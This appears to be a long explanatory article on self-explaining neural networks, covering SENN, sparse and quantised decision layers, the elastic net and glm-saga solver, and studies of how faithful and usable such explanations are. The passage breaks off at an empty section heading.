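# Self-explaining neural networks with sparse and quantised decision layers

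## The decision layer of a neural network and what it means to explain a decision

A self-explaining neural network is a classifier whose structure explains its answers. An ordinary image classifier turns a photograph into thousands of numbers and uses a weighted sum of them all to choose a label such as "northern cardinal", but that is too many numbers for a person to follow. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed networks (abbreviated SENN) that combine a small number of understandable features in a simple way. A group around Thomas Norrenbrock and Bodo Rosenhahn at Leibniz University Hannover has since developed a stricter version in a series of models called SLDD-Model, Q-SENN, QPM and CHiQPM. These models use only a few features for each class, and in the later ones each feature counts for a class, against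 it or not at all.

### From photograph to score

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, a deep stack of layers with millions of adjustable weights, turns the image into features. The decision layer turns the features into one score per class.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, is the usual backbone in this field. From a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it computes 2,048 feature maps, each a coarse grid of 7 by 7 numbers that covers the whole image. A high number means that the pattern the map responds to is present in that part of the image. The network learns these patterns in training, without anyone specifying them. It then averages each grid into a single number, the feature. A feature's value for a particular image is called its activation. The activation measures how strongly the pattern appears but not where, so anyone who wants to know what a feature responds to has to go back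 to its map.

The decision layer applies a linear formula, *y = Wf + b*, where *f* is the list of features and *W* is a table of weights with a row for each class and a column for each feature. The bias, *b*, holds one constant per class. The output, *y*, holds one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

In this invented example, a network scores a photograph of a northern cardinal, a red bird with a crest and a black face. Only five features have a weight for the cardinal class. The features are named for convenience, since a real network produces only numbers.

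| Feature | Activation | Weight for "cardinal" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Crest | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.80 |
| Black face | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Thick bill | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| White wing bar | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.28 |
| **Logit (bias left out)** | | | **4.72** |

Anyone can check this sum and see which features contributed most to it. They can also use it to work out how the logit would change if a feature were absent. If the crest were hidden and its activation were zero, the logit would drop to 2.92. If the summer tanager, a red bird without a crest, has a logit of 3.10 on the same photograph and no weight on the crest feature, then hiding the crest would give the tanager the higher logit, so the crest decided between the two species.

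The number of logits depends on the dataset, and three image datasets recur throughout this research. CUB-2011 contains nearly 12,000 pictures of 200 bird species. Its labels for attributes such as "red wing" let researchers compare learned features with the ones people use. Stanford Cars contains about 16,000 pictures of 196 kinds of car. ImageNet-1K is more varied, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

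### Sparse, low-dimensional and quantised layers

The baseline, an ordinary network called the dense model, uses the same formula with 2,048 terms for every class, which makes 409,600 weights for the 200 bird species. Showing only the largest terms can leave out most of the total. Suppose the top five contribute 0.2 each, or 1.0 together, while the other 2,043 average 0.002. Those smaller terms still add up to about 4.1. Someone would also have to work out what all 2,048 features respond to before a reader could understand the terms.

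*Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), which introduced the SLDD-Model, puts two limits on the layer. It must be sparse, meaning that few of its weights differ from zero. The target is an average of five non-zero weights per class (*n_wc*), which reduces the number of weights needed for the bird species from 409,600 to 1,000. The layer must also be low-dimensional, meaning that it uses few features in total (*n_f\**), usually 50 that all the classes share.

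A sparse decision layer can still give uninformative explanations if it draws on too many features overall. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) compares how many features different models use to classify the birds. A layer with at most five features per species on average, fitted to an ordinary ResNet-50, used 809 different features, and PIP-Net, an earlier interpretable model, used 731. With that many available, a feature can become a class detector, which recognises a single species as a whole, and saying "this is a cardinal because the cardinal feature is active" explains nothing. If 200 species use five features each from a pool of 50, each feature is used for 20 species on average, so it has to respond to something they have in common.

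Quantisation further restricts each weight to a few allowed values. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) uses ternary weights, which are plus, minus or zero, while QPM uses binary weights, which are one or zero. In the example above, ternary weights of +1 and −1 would give a logit of 5.3. More importantly, the reader no longer has to ask, for example, why the belly should have a weight of 0.9 and the bill only 0.5. The full description of the class becomes "red belly, crest, black face, thick bill, no white wing bar".

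Quantising the weights still leaves the activations continuous. *UFO* (2023), a method for explaining image classifiers through concepts, assumes that people reason more easily with "a bed is present" than with "bed, 0.74", and quantised weights alone do not provide such yes-or-no activations. However, Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that ternary weights push the features towards this behaviour during fine-tuning, the further training in which the backbone adapts to the fixed layer.

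Engineers also quantise networks to save memory and computing time. Quantisation for that purpose must include the backbone, which in ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, and the result does not need to be readable. Quantisation for readability changes only the decision layer and leaves the backbone at full precision. It saves very little memory or computing time, because the decision layer for the bird dataset holds less than 2 per cent of the dense network's weights.

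### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

The common alternative is to leave the network unchanged and explain its predictions afterwards, or "post hoc". For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), these maps remain among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers but have well-known faults: noise, instability, limited faithfulness and vulnerability to manipulation.

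Much of the distrust of saliency maps goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The study replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially as the weights are randomised. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test and a second one with shuffled training labels. The results are therefore evidence against particular methods, and against judging any map by eye, more than against saliency maps in general.

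Measurement has not settled the question either. A typical test alters the highlighted regions and records how far the network's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, points out that the result depends on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. Even a perfect map would leave much unexplained, since a bright patch on a bird's head does not show whether the colour or the shape mattered.

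In the cardinal example, the explanation must match the computation because both consist of the same five products. This is the advantage of a readable decision layer, but it covers only the last step. How the backbone computed 1.5 for "crest" is as obscure as in any other network. The label "crest" is also an explanation after the fact, because a person guessed it by looking at feature maps overlaid on photographs. If the feature responds to twigs as well as crests, the label misleads the reader even though the arithmetic is correct.

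Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers had applied the label to attention, the mechanism by which language networks weigh the words of a text, but later work cast doubt on whether attention weights reflect how those networks reach their answers. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, suggest using post-hoc methods to examine the parts of self-explaining networks that remain opaque.

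Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes how the model treats a class or a whole dataset. The full table for the cardinal is local because the activations belong to one photograph, but its column of weights is global because those weights are the same for every photograph. A saliency map is only local. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) relate this difference to how the model is used. No expert is available when a self-driving car classifies an object, so engineers need a global explanation that they can test before deployment. Local explanations become more valuable when an expert works alongside the model, as in medicine.

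### Fidelity and faithfulness

The literature uses the word "fidelity" for two unrelated properties. One is the match between an explanation and the computation behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to call this "faithfulness", and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn against confusing the two, because a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may rely on reasoning that the model never used. Authors who call faithfulness "fidelity" often use the word in a narrow sense, for how often a simple stand-in for the network, such as a decision tree, makes the same decision as the network.

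Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "fidelity" differently, to mean that the features in SENN should preserve the relevant information about the input. They also require diversity (the features should not overlap) and grounding (people should be able to understand them). They treat faithfulness as a separate criterion, which concerns whether the features with high relevance scores really are the important ones.

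Q-SENN adopts SENN's fidelity criterion and measures it as classification accuracy, on the reasoning that features which had lost relevant information could not support correct answers. This is a fair way to measure whether information is preserved, but it gives the dense ResNet-50, whose decision layer is unreadable, slightly higher fidelity on the bird images (86.7 per cent) than Q-SENN (85.9 per cent). A high score on this measure is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful, only that the network classifies accurately.

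### Where the number five comes from

The preference for five features per class comes from psychology. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue in *Take 5* that people can consider seven plus or minus two aspects at once, and they choose the lower end so that everybody can follow. They cite Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which contains no experiment on whether people can follow a decision.

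Miller reviewed simpler tasks. Listeners identifying the pitch of single tones could keep only about six pitches apart. People repeating lists of words or digits managed roughly seven items, and people shown flashes of dots made no errors up to five or six dots. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat these limits as a single process, and suspected that the recurring seven was a coincidence. Listeners did better in the task closest to reading a list of features. When sounds varied in eight respects and listeners made only a yes-or-no judgement on each, they could distinguish about 120 kinds. Miller guessed that people can handle about ten attributes together, but added that no objective evidence supported the guess.

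Later research on memory has tended to lower the number. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, puts the limit at about three items when people must attend to all of them at once. He also prints an email in which Miller recalls occasionally stepping in when someone over-generalised from the article, apparently without having read it. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes the measurement of the limit as still debated. Miller's article is weak support for a rule about the length of explanations, because the limit applies to what people can hold in mind, and they can reread an explanation on a screen.

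Direct tests suggest a looser limit on the length of explanations. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, gave 125 people explanations of different lengths and asked them to find the listed concepts in images. Participants recognised 71.7 per cent of the concepts per image when there were eight and 56.8 per cent when there were 32, and most wanted no more than 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) bases its standard on this study and favours explanations of eight concepts or fewer. Five is well within that range, but the data don't show that it is better than, for example, eight.

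Being able to read a model also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone received the same predictions, but some saw a model with two features and others one with eight, and only some could see the weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, which supports keeping explanations short, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than the others did. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload,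 and when they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, this disadvantage nearly disappeared.

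## The first self-explaining neural networks

SENN, the framework that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published in 2018, lets the weights vary from one input to the next. The weight of "crest", which is 1.2 for every photograph in the cardinal example, could be 1.2 for one photograph and 0.3 for another. This makes the model more powerful, but a reader can rely on the weights only if they change slowly as the input changes, and much of the framework's mathematics is meant to ensure that they do.

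### From a linear model to a network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression, a weighted sum of the inputs with fixed weights. They call it interpretable because the inputs are measured quantities, each weight shows how its input raises or lowers the result, and addition keeps the contributions separate. A linear model of raw pixels is too simple for most images, so they make the model more flexible in stages while trying to keep these properties.

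They first let the weights depend on the input. A neural network, θ, computes a weight for each term of the sum from the input. If θ could produce any weights for any input, the model would be about as powerful as an ordinary deep network and no easier to understand, so similar inputs must get similar weights.

Next, they replace the raw inputs with features. A single pixel means little to a person, whereas a stroke or a texture may mean something. A second network computes a small number of features, which they call "basis concepts", and the score of a class becomes

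*y(x) = θ₁(x)f₁(x) + θ₂(x)f₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)fₖ(x)*

This is the formula of the ordinary decision layer, without the bias and with θ(x) in place of the fixed table *W*. (The original paper writes *h* for the features and *f* for the output.) The definition also allows other ways of combining the products, as long as the products do not interact and a larger product never lowers the score, but all the experiments use the plain sum.

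The explanation of a prediction lists each feature's activation and its weight for the predicted class. A reader needs both numbers because a feature with a positive weight and a negative activation counts against the class, as one of four graduate students who rebuilt SENN from scratch points out in the blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*.

### The training loss

A toy model with one input, used directly as its only feature, shows why the weights have to change slowly. Let the weight equal the input, so that θ(x) = x and the output is x². At x = 3 the weight is 3, so a reader who treats the formula as linear would expect an increase of 0.1 in the input to raise the output by 0.3. The output actually rises by 0.61, from 9 to 9.61, because the weight increases too.

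Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require that, close to any input *x₀*, the weights change by no more than a constant multiple of the change in the features:

*‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖*

The constant *L* may differ from one input to another. To push a network towards this condition they use a penalty that they can compute during training:

*L_stable = ‖∇y(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖*

Here the gradient, ∇y(x), lists how fast the score changes with each pixel, and the Jacobian, J(x), is a table of how fast each feature changes with each pixel. If the weights were constant, the two terms would be equal, because by the product rule any difference between them comes from changes in the weights. In the toy model, the gradient at x = 3 is 6 and the weight accounts for only 3 of it, so the penalty is 3.

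The full training loss has three terms:

*L = L_class + λL_stable + ξL_rec*

*L_class* is the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The second term is the stability penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the network may give up for steadier weights. The third term covers two of the three conditions on the features. For fidelity, a decoder network has to rebuild the image from the features alone, and *L_rec* measures how badly it does so. For diversity, a sparsity penalty allows only a few features to be active for each image. (In the later models "sparse" refers to the weights instead.)

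This only partly meets the diversity condition, since two features can both be rarely active and still respond to the same thing. The loss has no term for grounding, the condition that people should understand the features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the training images that activate a feature most strongly and leave the reader to work out what the images have in common.

### Results on digits and tables

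The main image experiments used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. SENN classified 99.11 per cent of the test digits correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7 per cent with the strongest one. On COMPAS, a table of defendants' records labelled with risk scores from a company's software, it reached 82.02 per cent, against 78.54 per cent for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 78.56 per cent, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of that size.

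Some of the explanations were useful. When SENN mistook a deer for a ship, the features suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". For two defendants whose records differed only in whether they were listed as African American, the network trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations than the one trained without it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by searching the neighbourhood of an input for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the change in what it explains. On their conference poster, this ratio for one handwritten 7 is 0.01 for SENN, 0.91 for the best saliency method tested, and 6.23 for LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around a single input.

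These numbers are not directly comparable, because the ratio divides by the change in the pixels for the post-hoc methods, whereas for SENN it divides the change in the weights by the change in the features. If a tiny change to the image altered the features completely but left the weights unchanged, SENN would score as almost perfectly stable, even though the reader would see a different explanation.

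The students who tried to reproduce the results matched the accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* reports that accuracy fell much faster than in the original paper as the penalty grew. They also struggled to find any example whose explanation made sense. They then replaced the feature network with one designed to separate independent properties, such as a digit's width and its slant, but the features still overlapped.

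### Changing the explanation without changing the answer

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) showed that the features can change while the weights stay the same. They trained a SENN with 12 features on MNIST, using the original code. Starting from an image such as a 9, they searched for small pixel changes, none larger than 0.3, that would bring its features as close as possible to those of a chosen 2, while penalising any change in the predicted digit.

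The altered image still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as a 9, but its features now resembled those of the 2. The weights hardly changed, which surprised the researchers, who had expected them to respond as if the network had been shown a 2. Across the test set, an altered digit's features were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than an unaltered digit's features were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

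In the second half of the study, which matters more for the later models, Zheng and colleagues attacked PrototypeDL, a network that measures how far an image is from each of 15 learned example digits and combines the distances with constant weights. This attack also worked, even though constant weights satisfy SENN's stability condition perfectly. One image of a 2 was initially at distances of 0.23 and 0.34 from the network's two example 2s. After the attack, those distances were 1.29 and 1.12, and the nearest example was a 0, at 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2, although its explanation now showed a 0 as the most similar example.

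These attacks are deliberate, so they do not show that ordinary noise has the same effect. They do show that the stability condition covers only half of the explanation, and perhaps the wrong half. To fix this, Zheng and colleagues proposed training the feature network on attacked images and adding a stability condition for the features.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) developed the first defence for concept bottleneck models, a related type of network whose features people have named and labelled in advance. An attacker can, for example, make such a network report large bone spurs in a knee X-ray without changing its grade for the disease. Their defence, which includes training on attacked images, made the features harder to manipulate, but they did not test it on SENN. The problem also remains open for concept bottleneck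 models. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) describes their security as poorly understood and proposes another training penalty.

In *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025) tested attacks on SENN's predictions. SENN still classified 97 per cent of MNIST digits correctly at an attack strength that had reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 30 per cent in an earlier study. However, they altered the images using the losses of SENN's separate components rather than the whole network's classification loss, which probably made the attack weaker.

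### Why SENN did not reach complex images

The first obstacle was memory, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that the standard SENN code needed too much to run on the CUB bird photographs. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, could not run it on them either, and traced the problem to two parts of the training loss, one that uses a decoder and one that uses a Jacobian. The decoder is usually about as large as the network that computes the features, and the Jacobian grows with the image. With 50 features, the Jacobian has 39,200 entries for an MNIST digit and about 7.5 million for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, and training has to compute it for every image. Memory use also grows with the number of classes, since 50 features and 200 species require 10,000 weights per photograph.

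Sawada and Nakamura replaced the decoder with a much smaller network and computed the penalty from the output of a shared backbone instead of from the pixels. This reduced the Jacobian for the bird images to 1.4 per cent of its former size. Their modified SENN misclassified 19.1 per cent of the birds, slightly fewer than a concept bottleneck model (19.9 per cent). However, in a follow-up on street scenes, *C-SENN* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022), they judged the modified network's features hard to interpret and added further training terms. Accuracy improved and the features focused on smaller regions, but the features correlated only weakly with the reasons human annotators had listed, such as a green light.

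Other groups ran versions of SENN on photographs, but with considerably lower accuracy than ordinary networks. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured 64.2 per cent for SENN on the birds, against 73.1 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18, and 67.3 against 78.6 per cent on 200 ImageNet classes. On MNIST the gap was only 0.3 points. They attribute the difference to the reconstruction term. The strokes of a 7 are nearly always in the same places, so a few numbers are enough to redraw it, whereas a bird can be anywhere in a photograph, in any pose and against any background. A few features that had to encode all this would have little capacity left for what distinguishes the species.

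Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, attributed more of the problem to the network that computes the weights. They replaced it with simple layers, kept a decoder, and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 58.55 to 65.09 per cent with about 60 per cent of SENN's memory and training time. However, their predictions also come straight from the backbone instead of passing through the features that explain them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from replacing that network.

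### Making the weights constant

The product rule suggests a more radical simplification, which is to make the weights constant. The stability penalty measures the part of the score's change that comes from moving weights, so with constant weights it is zero for every input and need not be computed. The Jacobian and the network that produces the weights are no longer needed either. Norrenbrock and colleagues define Q-SENN as a SENN with constant ternary weights. They argue that constant weights are more stable than SENN requires, and that without the compute-intensive optimisation the method can handle datasets as large as ImageNet. Q-SENN also needs no decoder, because it measures fidelity by accuracy. Constant weights also provide a global explanation of each class, which SENN cannot offer, but they do not protect the features against the attack of Zheng and colleagues, as PrototypeDL shows.

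With constant weights, the model can no longer weigh the same feature differently in different images. Female northern cardinals, for example, are mostly brown. A SENN could give "red belly" a high weight in photographs of males and rely more on the crest and bill in photographs of females. A layer with constant weights uses the same weights for both, so in the earlier example a bird without the red belly loses 1.80 points from its logit. Ji and colleagues note that a model with the same weights for all inputs is usually an ordinary linear model of its features.

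*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) keeps the flexible weights but drops the penalty. Each unit computes its own weights from its input, and its design encourages those weights to align with patterns in the image. This gives a faithful account of how much each pixel contributed, but it doesn't produce a short list of features.

In the SENN for CIFAR-10, the network that computed the features had only two convolutional layers, while the one that computed the weights had five, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola relied mainly on the weights for the model's power. A model with constant weights has to get its flexibility from the backbone instead. Its features must already allow for pose, lighting and differences between the sexes, so more of the computation happens in the unexplained backbone.

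## Sparse decision layers fitted to a finished network

An ordinary classifier already has a decision layer with constant weights, so one way to get a readable model is to keep a trained network and make only that layer sparse. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) did this for image and text classifiers in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. Researchers had already found, for example, that some skin-lesion detectors rely on irrelevant visual artefacts. Wong and colleagues wanted a general debugging tool because most such discoveries had required in-depth study by experts.

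Freezing the backbone makes the sparse layer much easier to fit. The network computes its features only once for each training image, and the remaining task is fitting a linear classifier, which statisticians have studied for decades. Freezing also makes the dense and sparse layers easy to compare, because they use the same 2,048 features and differ only in their weights.

### The elastic net

The obvious way to get a sparse layer is to delete the small weights of the dense one. But training adjusted the large weights to work alongside the small ones, and without them the large ones may no longer be the best choice. Wong and colleagues therefore fit a new layer with the elastic net, a method from Zou and Hastie's *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (2005). It looks for the weights *W* and biases *b* that minimise

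*L_class + λ[α‖W‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖W‖₂²]*

*L_class* is the usual classification loss, as in SENN. The expression in square brackets is a penalty on the weights, where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖W‖₂² is the sum of their squares. λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss, and α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two sums. The *glm_saga* page on PyPI, the Python package index, gives 0.8 and 0.99 as typical values of α, so most of the penalty usually falls on the absolute values.

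The penalty on absolute values makes the layer sparse. Suppose a weight of 0.01 does almost nothing for accuracy. Setting it to zero lowers the sum of absolute values by 0.01, but it lowers half the sum of squares by only 0.00005. A penalty on squares alone would therefore leave thousands of tiny weights in place. The absolute-value penalty also shrinks useful weights below the values that would be best for accuracy, because taking 0.01 off a weight of 1.2 lowers the sum by the same 0.01.

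The squared term matters when two features are near duplicates. Suppose two features respond identically to a bird's crest. Giving one a weight of 1.2 and the other zero produces the same logit as giving each 0.6. The absolute values add up to 1.2 either way, but half the sum of squares is 0.72 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so the squared term favours sharing the weight. Strongly correlated inputs therefore tend to enter or leave the model together, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect. This makes the selection less arbitrary, but a reader with room for only a few features may get two that both respond to the crest.

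The features must also have the same scale, because the penalty would otherwise fall hardest on features with small values, which need large weights. The solver therefore requires features with a mean of zero and a variance of one. This slightly changes how to read a product in the table for the cardinal. A normalised activation of zero means an average amount of crest. A bird with no crest has a negative activation, which lowers the score of any class with a positive weight for that feature.

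### The regularisation path and the glm-saga solver

Nobody knows in advance which λ will give, say, 20 features per class, so Wong and colleagues compute a series of layers, called the regularisation path. It starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is zero, where the layer has only its biases and makes the same prediction for every image. λ then falls through 100 values, each about 7 per cent below the last, to a thousandth of its starting value. As λ falls, more weights become non-zero and accuracy generally rises. The user then picks a layer from the series. Wong and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that tenth was no more than 5 per cent below the best.

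The path also ranks the features, since those that enter a class's row early are roughly the ones that improve accuracy most when only a few are allowed. In the examples Wong and colleagues inspected, the early features appeared to match the object better than the later ones.

Computing 100 layers was difficult in practice because the standard program, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time. This works well for a few thousand examples but makes poor use of a graphics processor. Like glmnet, its replacement, glm-saga, starts each fit from the previous solution, but it updates all the weights at once using SAGA, a form of gradient descent.

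Stochastic gradient descent uses a small batch of images to estimate how the weights should change, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. SAGA stores the last gradient computed for each training image. At each step, it takes the new gradients for the batch, subtracts the stored gradients for the same images, and adds the average of all stored gradients. Near the solution, the new and stored gradients almost cancel, so the step is close to the one the full dataset would give.

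After each step, the solver applies the penalty by moving every weight a small fixed amount towards zero and setting any weight that would cross zero to zero. If the amount were 0.05, a weight of 0.90 would become 0.85 and a weight of 0.03 would become zero. The squared part of the penalty shrinks the weights slightly further. Ordinary training software handles this kind of penalty badly because it relies on gradients, and the penalty has a corner at zero.

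For ImageNet, a table of full gradients would hold about 2.6 trillion numbers, 2,048 × 1,000 for each of 1.28 million images. In a linear model, however, an image's gradient is its features multiplied by the layer's error on each class. The features are already available, so the table needs only the 1,000 errors per image, about 1.3 billion numbers in total, which fit in a graphics processor's memory. This shortcut puts the solver slightly outside the conditions under which it has been proved to converge quickly, but Wong and colleagues found that it still did so in practice.

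On 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, glmnet took 776 minutes to compute a full regularisation path and glm-saga took 33. On 1,000 photographs glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes to glm-saga's 9. These times reflect the hardware as well as the algorithm, since glmnet ran on a six-core processor and glm-saga ran on a graphics card, as it was designed to do. On ImageNet, glm-saga computed the path in about six hours. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) still uses glm-saga to fit its last layer and keeps α at 0.99.

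### Accuracy with fewer features

On ImageNet, the sparse layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. Its accuracy was 72.24 per cent, compared with 74.03 per cent for the dense layer. Accuracy fell more in a wider network, from 77.07 to 73.48 per cent. On Places-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, it fell from 83.30 to 77.40 per cent.

The text classifiers used BERT, a language network that turns a sentence into a list of features. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the sparse layer reached an accuracy of 90.37 per cent and the dense one 91.51 per cent. Classifiers of toxic comments needed fewer than ten features per class. Wong and colleagues report that sparsity improved these classifiers, but in their full results accuracy rose for only one of twelve combinations of network and comment type, from 72.72 to 77.14 per cent for one network detecting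 insults. It fell for the other eleven, by up to 8.5 points.

These losses are modest because 20 or 30 features are still quite a lot. When Norrenbrock and colleagues allowed at most five per class, the same method reached only 58.0 per cent on ImageNet, so they fine-tuned the features afterwards.

Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* that sparse decision layers often lose accuracy partly because of the elastic net penalty. Their layer allows no negative weights, treats the weights as probability distributions, and sets small values to zero using a threshold. With the backbone frozen, it classified 75.7 per cent of ImageNet correctly with 0.24 per cent of its weights non-zero. However, the layer weighs new features that small trained networks compute from the backbone's features, so this is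 not an equal comparison with the elastic net.

### What the largest features leave out

If a few features dominate a dense layer, it might be enough to show the reader only those. Lenders in the United States explain credit decisions in much this way, by giving the principal reasons. Wong and colleagues tested the idea by keeping only the features with the largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text, and measuring the resulting accuracy. They then removed those features and kept all the others.

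| Task | Dense: all | Dense: largest only | Dense: without largest | Sparse: all | Sparse: largest only | Sparse: without largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Film reviews | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 82.47 | 82.33 | 50.00 |

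The film reviews give the clearest result. Using only its five largest features, the dense layer classified 53.10 per cent of the reviews correctly, where guessing would get about 50 per cent. Without those five, it was almost as accurate as before. An explanation that listed them would therefore include features the classifier could do without and omit the ones it relied on. In the sparse layer, the five largest features reproduced the full accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to about chance. The contrast is weaker on ImageNet, where the ten largest features gave 69.78 per cent accuracy in the sparse layer and 58.46 per cent in the dense one.

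On Places-10, by contrast, the ten largest features of the dense layer were enough on their own, and so were all the other features without them. The dense layer contains the same information many times over, so a short list of features can be sufficient and still be only one of several sets that lead to the answer.

Part of the collapse in the text tasks may be an artefact. On several types of toxic comment, the truncated dense layer scored exactly 50.00 per cent on a test set that was half toxic. This suggests that it gave every comment the same label, which can happen when removing hundreds of terms shifts all the scores in one direction, even if the remaining features still separate the comments. A fairer test would refit the bias after truncation. The practical conclusion stands, because a reader who sees only five terms doesn't know how far the scores have shifted.

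The test shows that shortening an explanation of a dense layer can make it unfaithful to the computation, while an explanation of a sparse layer hardly needs shortening. But the sparse layer is a new classifier with its own weights, so its explanations are faithful to its own decisions, and applying them to the original network requires separate evidence. Similar accuracy is weak evidence, because two classifiers can be right equally often and make different mistakes.

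### The human study

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the sparse layer to predict the model's behaviour. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, five features that the model used to recognise a class, without naming the class. The workers saw each feature's weight and its feature visualisation, an artificial image optimised to activate the feature as strongly as possible. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the unnamed class, even if the photograph actually showed something else.

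The study used ten tasks for each of 100 ImageNet classes, giving 1,000 trials each for the sparse and dense layers. Five workers saw each task, and a majority vote weighted by their stated confidence decided the answer. This answer was correct in 63.02 per cent of trials with the sparse layer and 35.61 per cent with the dense layer, barely more than the 33.33 per cent expected from guessing.

The workers may simply have recognised the object in the visualisations and picked the photograph that contained it, which would test their knowledge of quills or snorkels more than their understanding of the model. The results partly address this concern. When the correct photograph came from a class other than the hidden one, so that the model was responding to something other than the object itself, the workers still chose correctly in 57.33 per cent of trials with the sparse layer, against 30.64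 per cent with the dense one. When it came from the hidden class, they chose correctly in 72.22 per cent of trials with the sparse layer and 44.02 per cent with the dense one.

Choosing the five features at random favours the sparse layer. They were drawn from those with at least 5 per cent of the largest weight. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five of them made up a fair part of the decision, whereas five from a dense layer could be a tiny part of it. This is a real disadvantage of dense layers, but the study does not show how people would have done with the five features that had the largest weights in the dense layer.

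The task was also much easier than predicting which of 1,000 labels a network will give to one photograph, because the model gave the three photographs such different probabilities. One was in the top 0.01 per cent of all test images, another was around the 98th percentile, and the third was between the 90th and 95th. Wong and colleagues had also trained the network, unusually, on attacked images, because the visualisations of ordinary networks are often hard to make out. With the sparse layer, it classified only 57.65 per cent of ImageNet correctly.

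Later work has raised doubts about the visualisations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network treats photographs. They also found that unmanipulated networks process visualisations very differently from natural images. The workers' success suggests that the pictures carried some real information in this case, but it doesn't establish that they showed what each feature responds to. *VITAL* (2025) has since produced visualisations that did better than earlier ones in a study with 58 participants. Clearer pictures make such a study easier to run with an ordinary network, but doubt remains about what the pictures leave out.

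### A debiased classifier with the opposite bias

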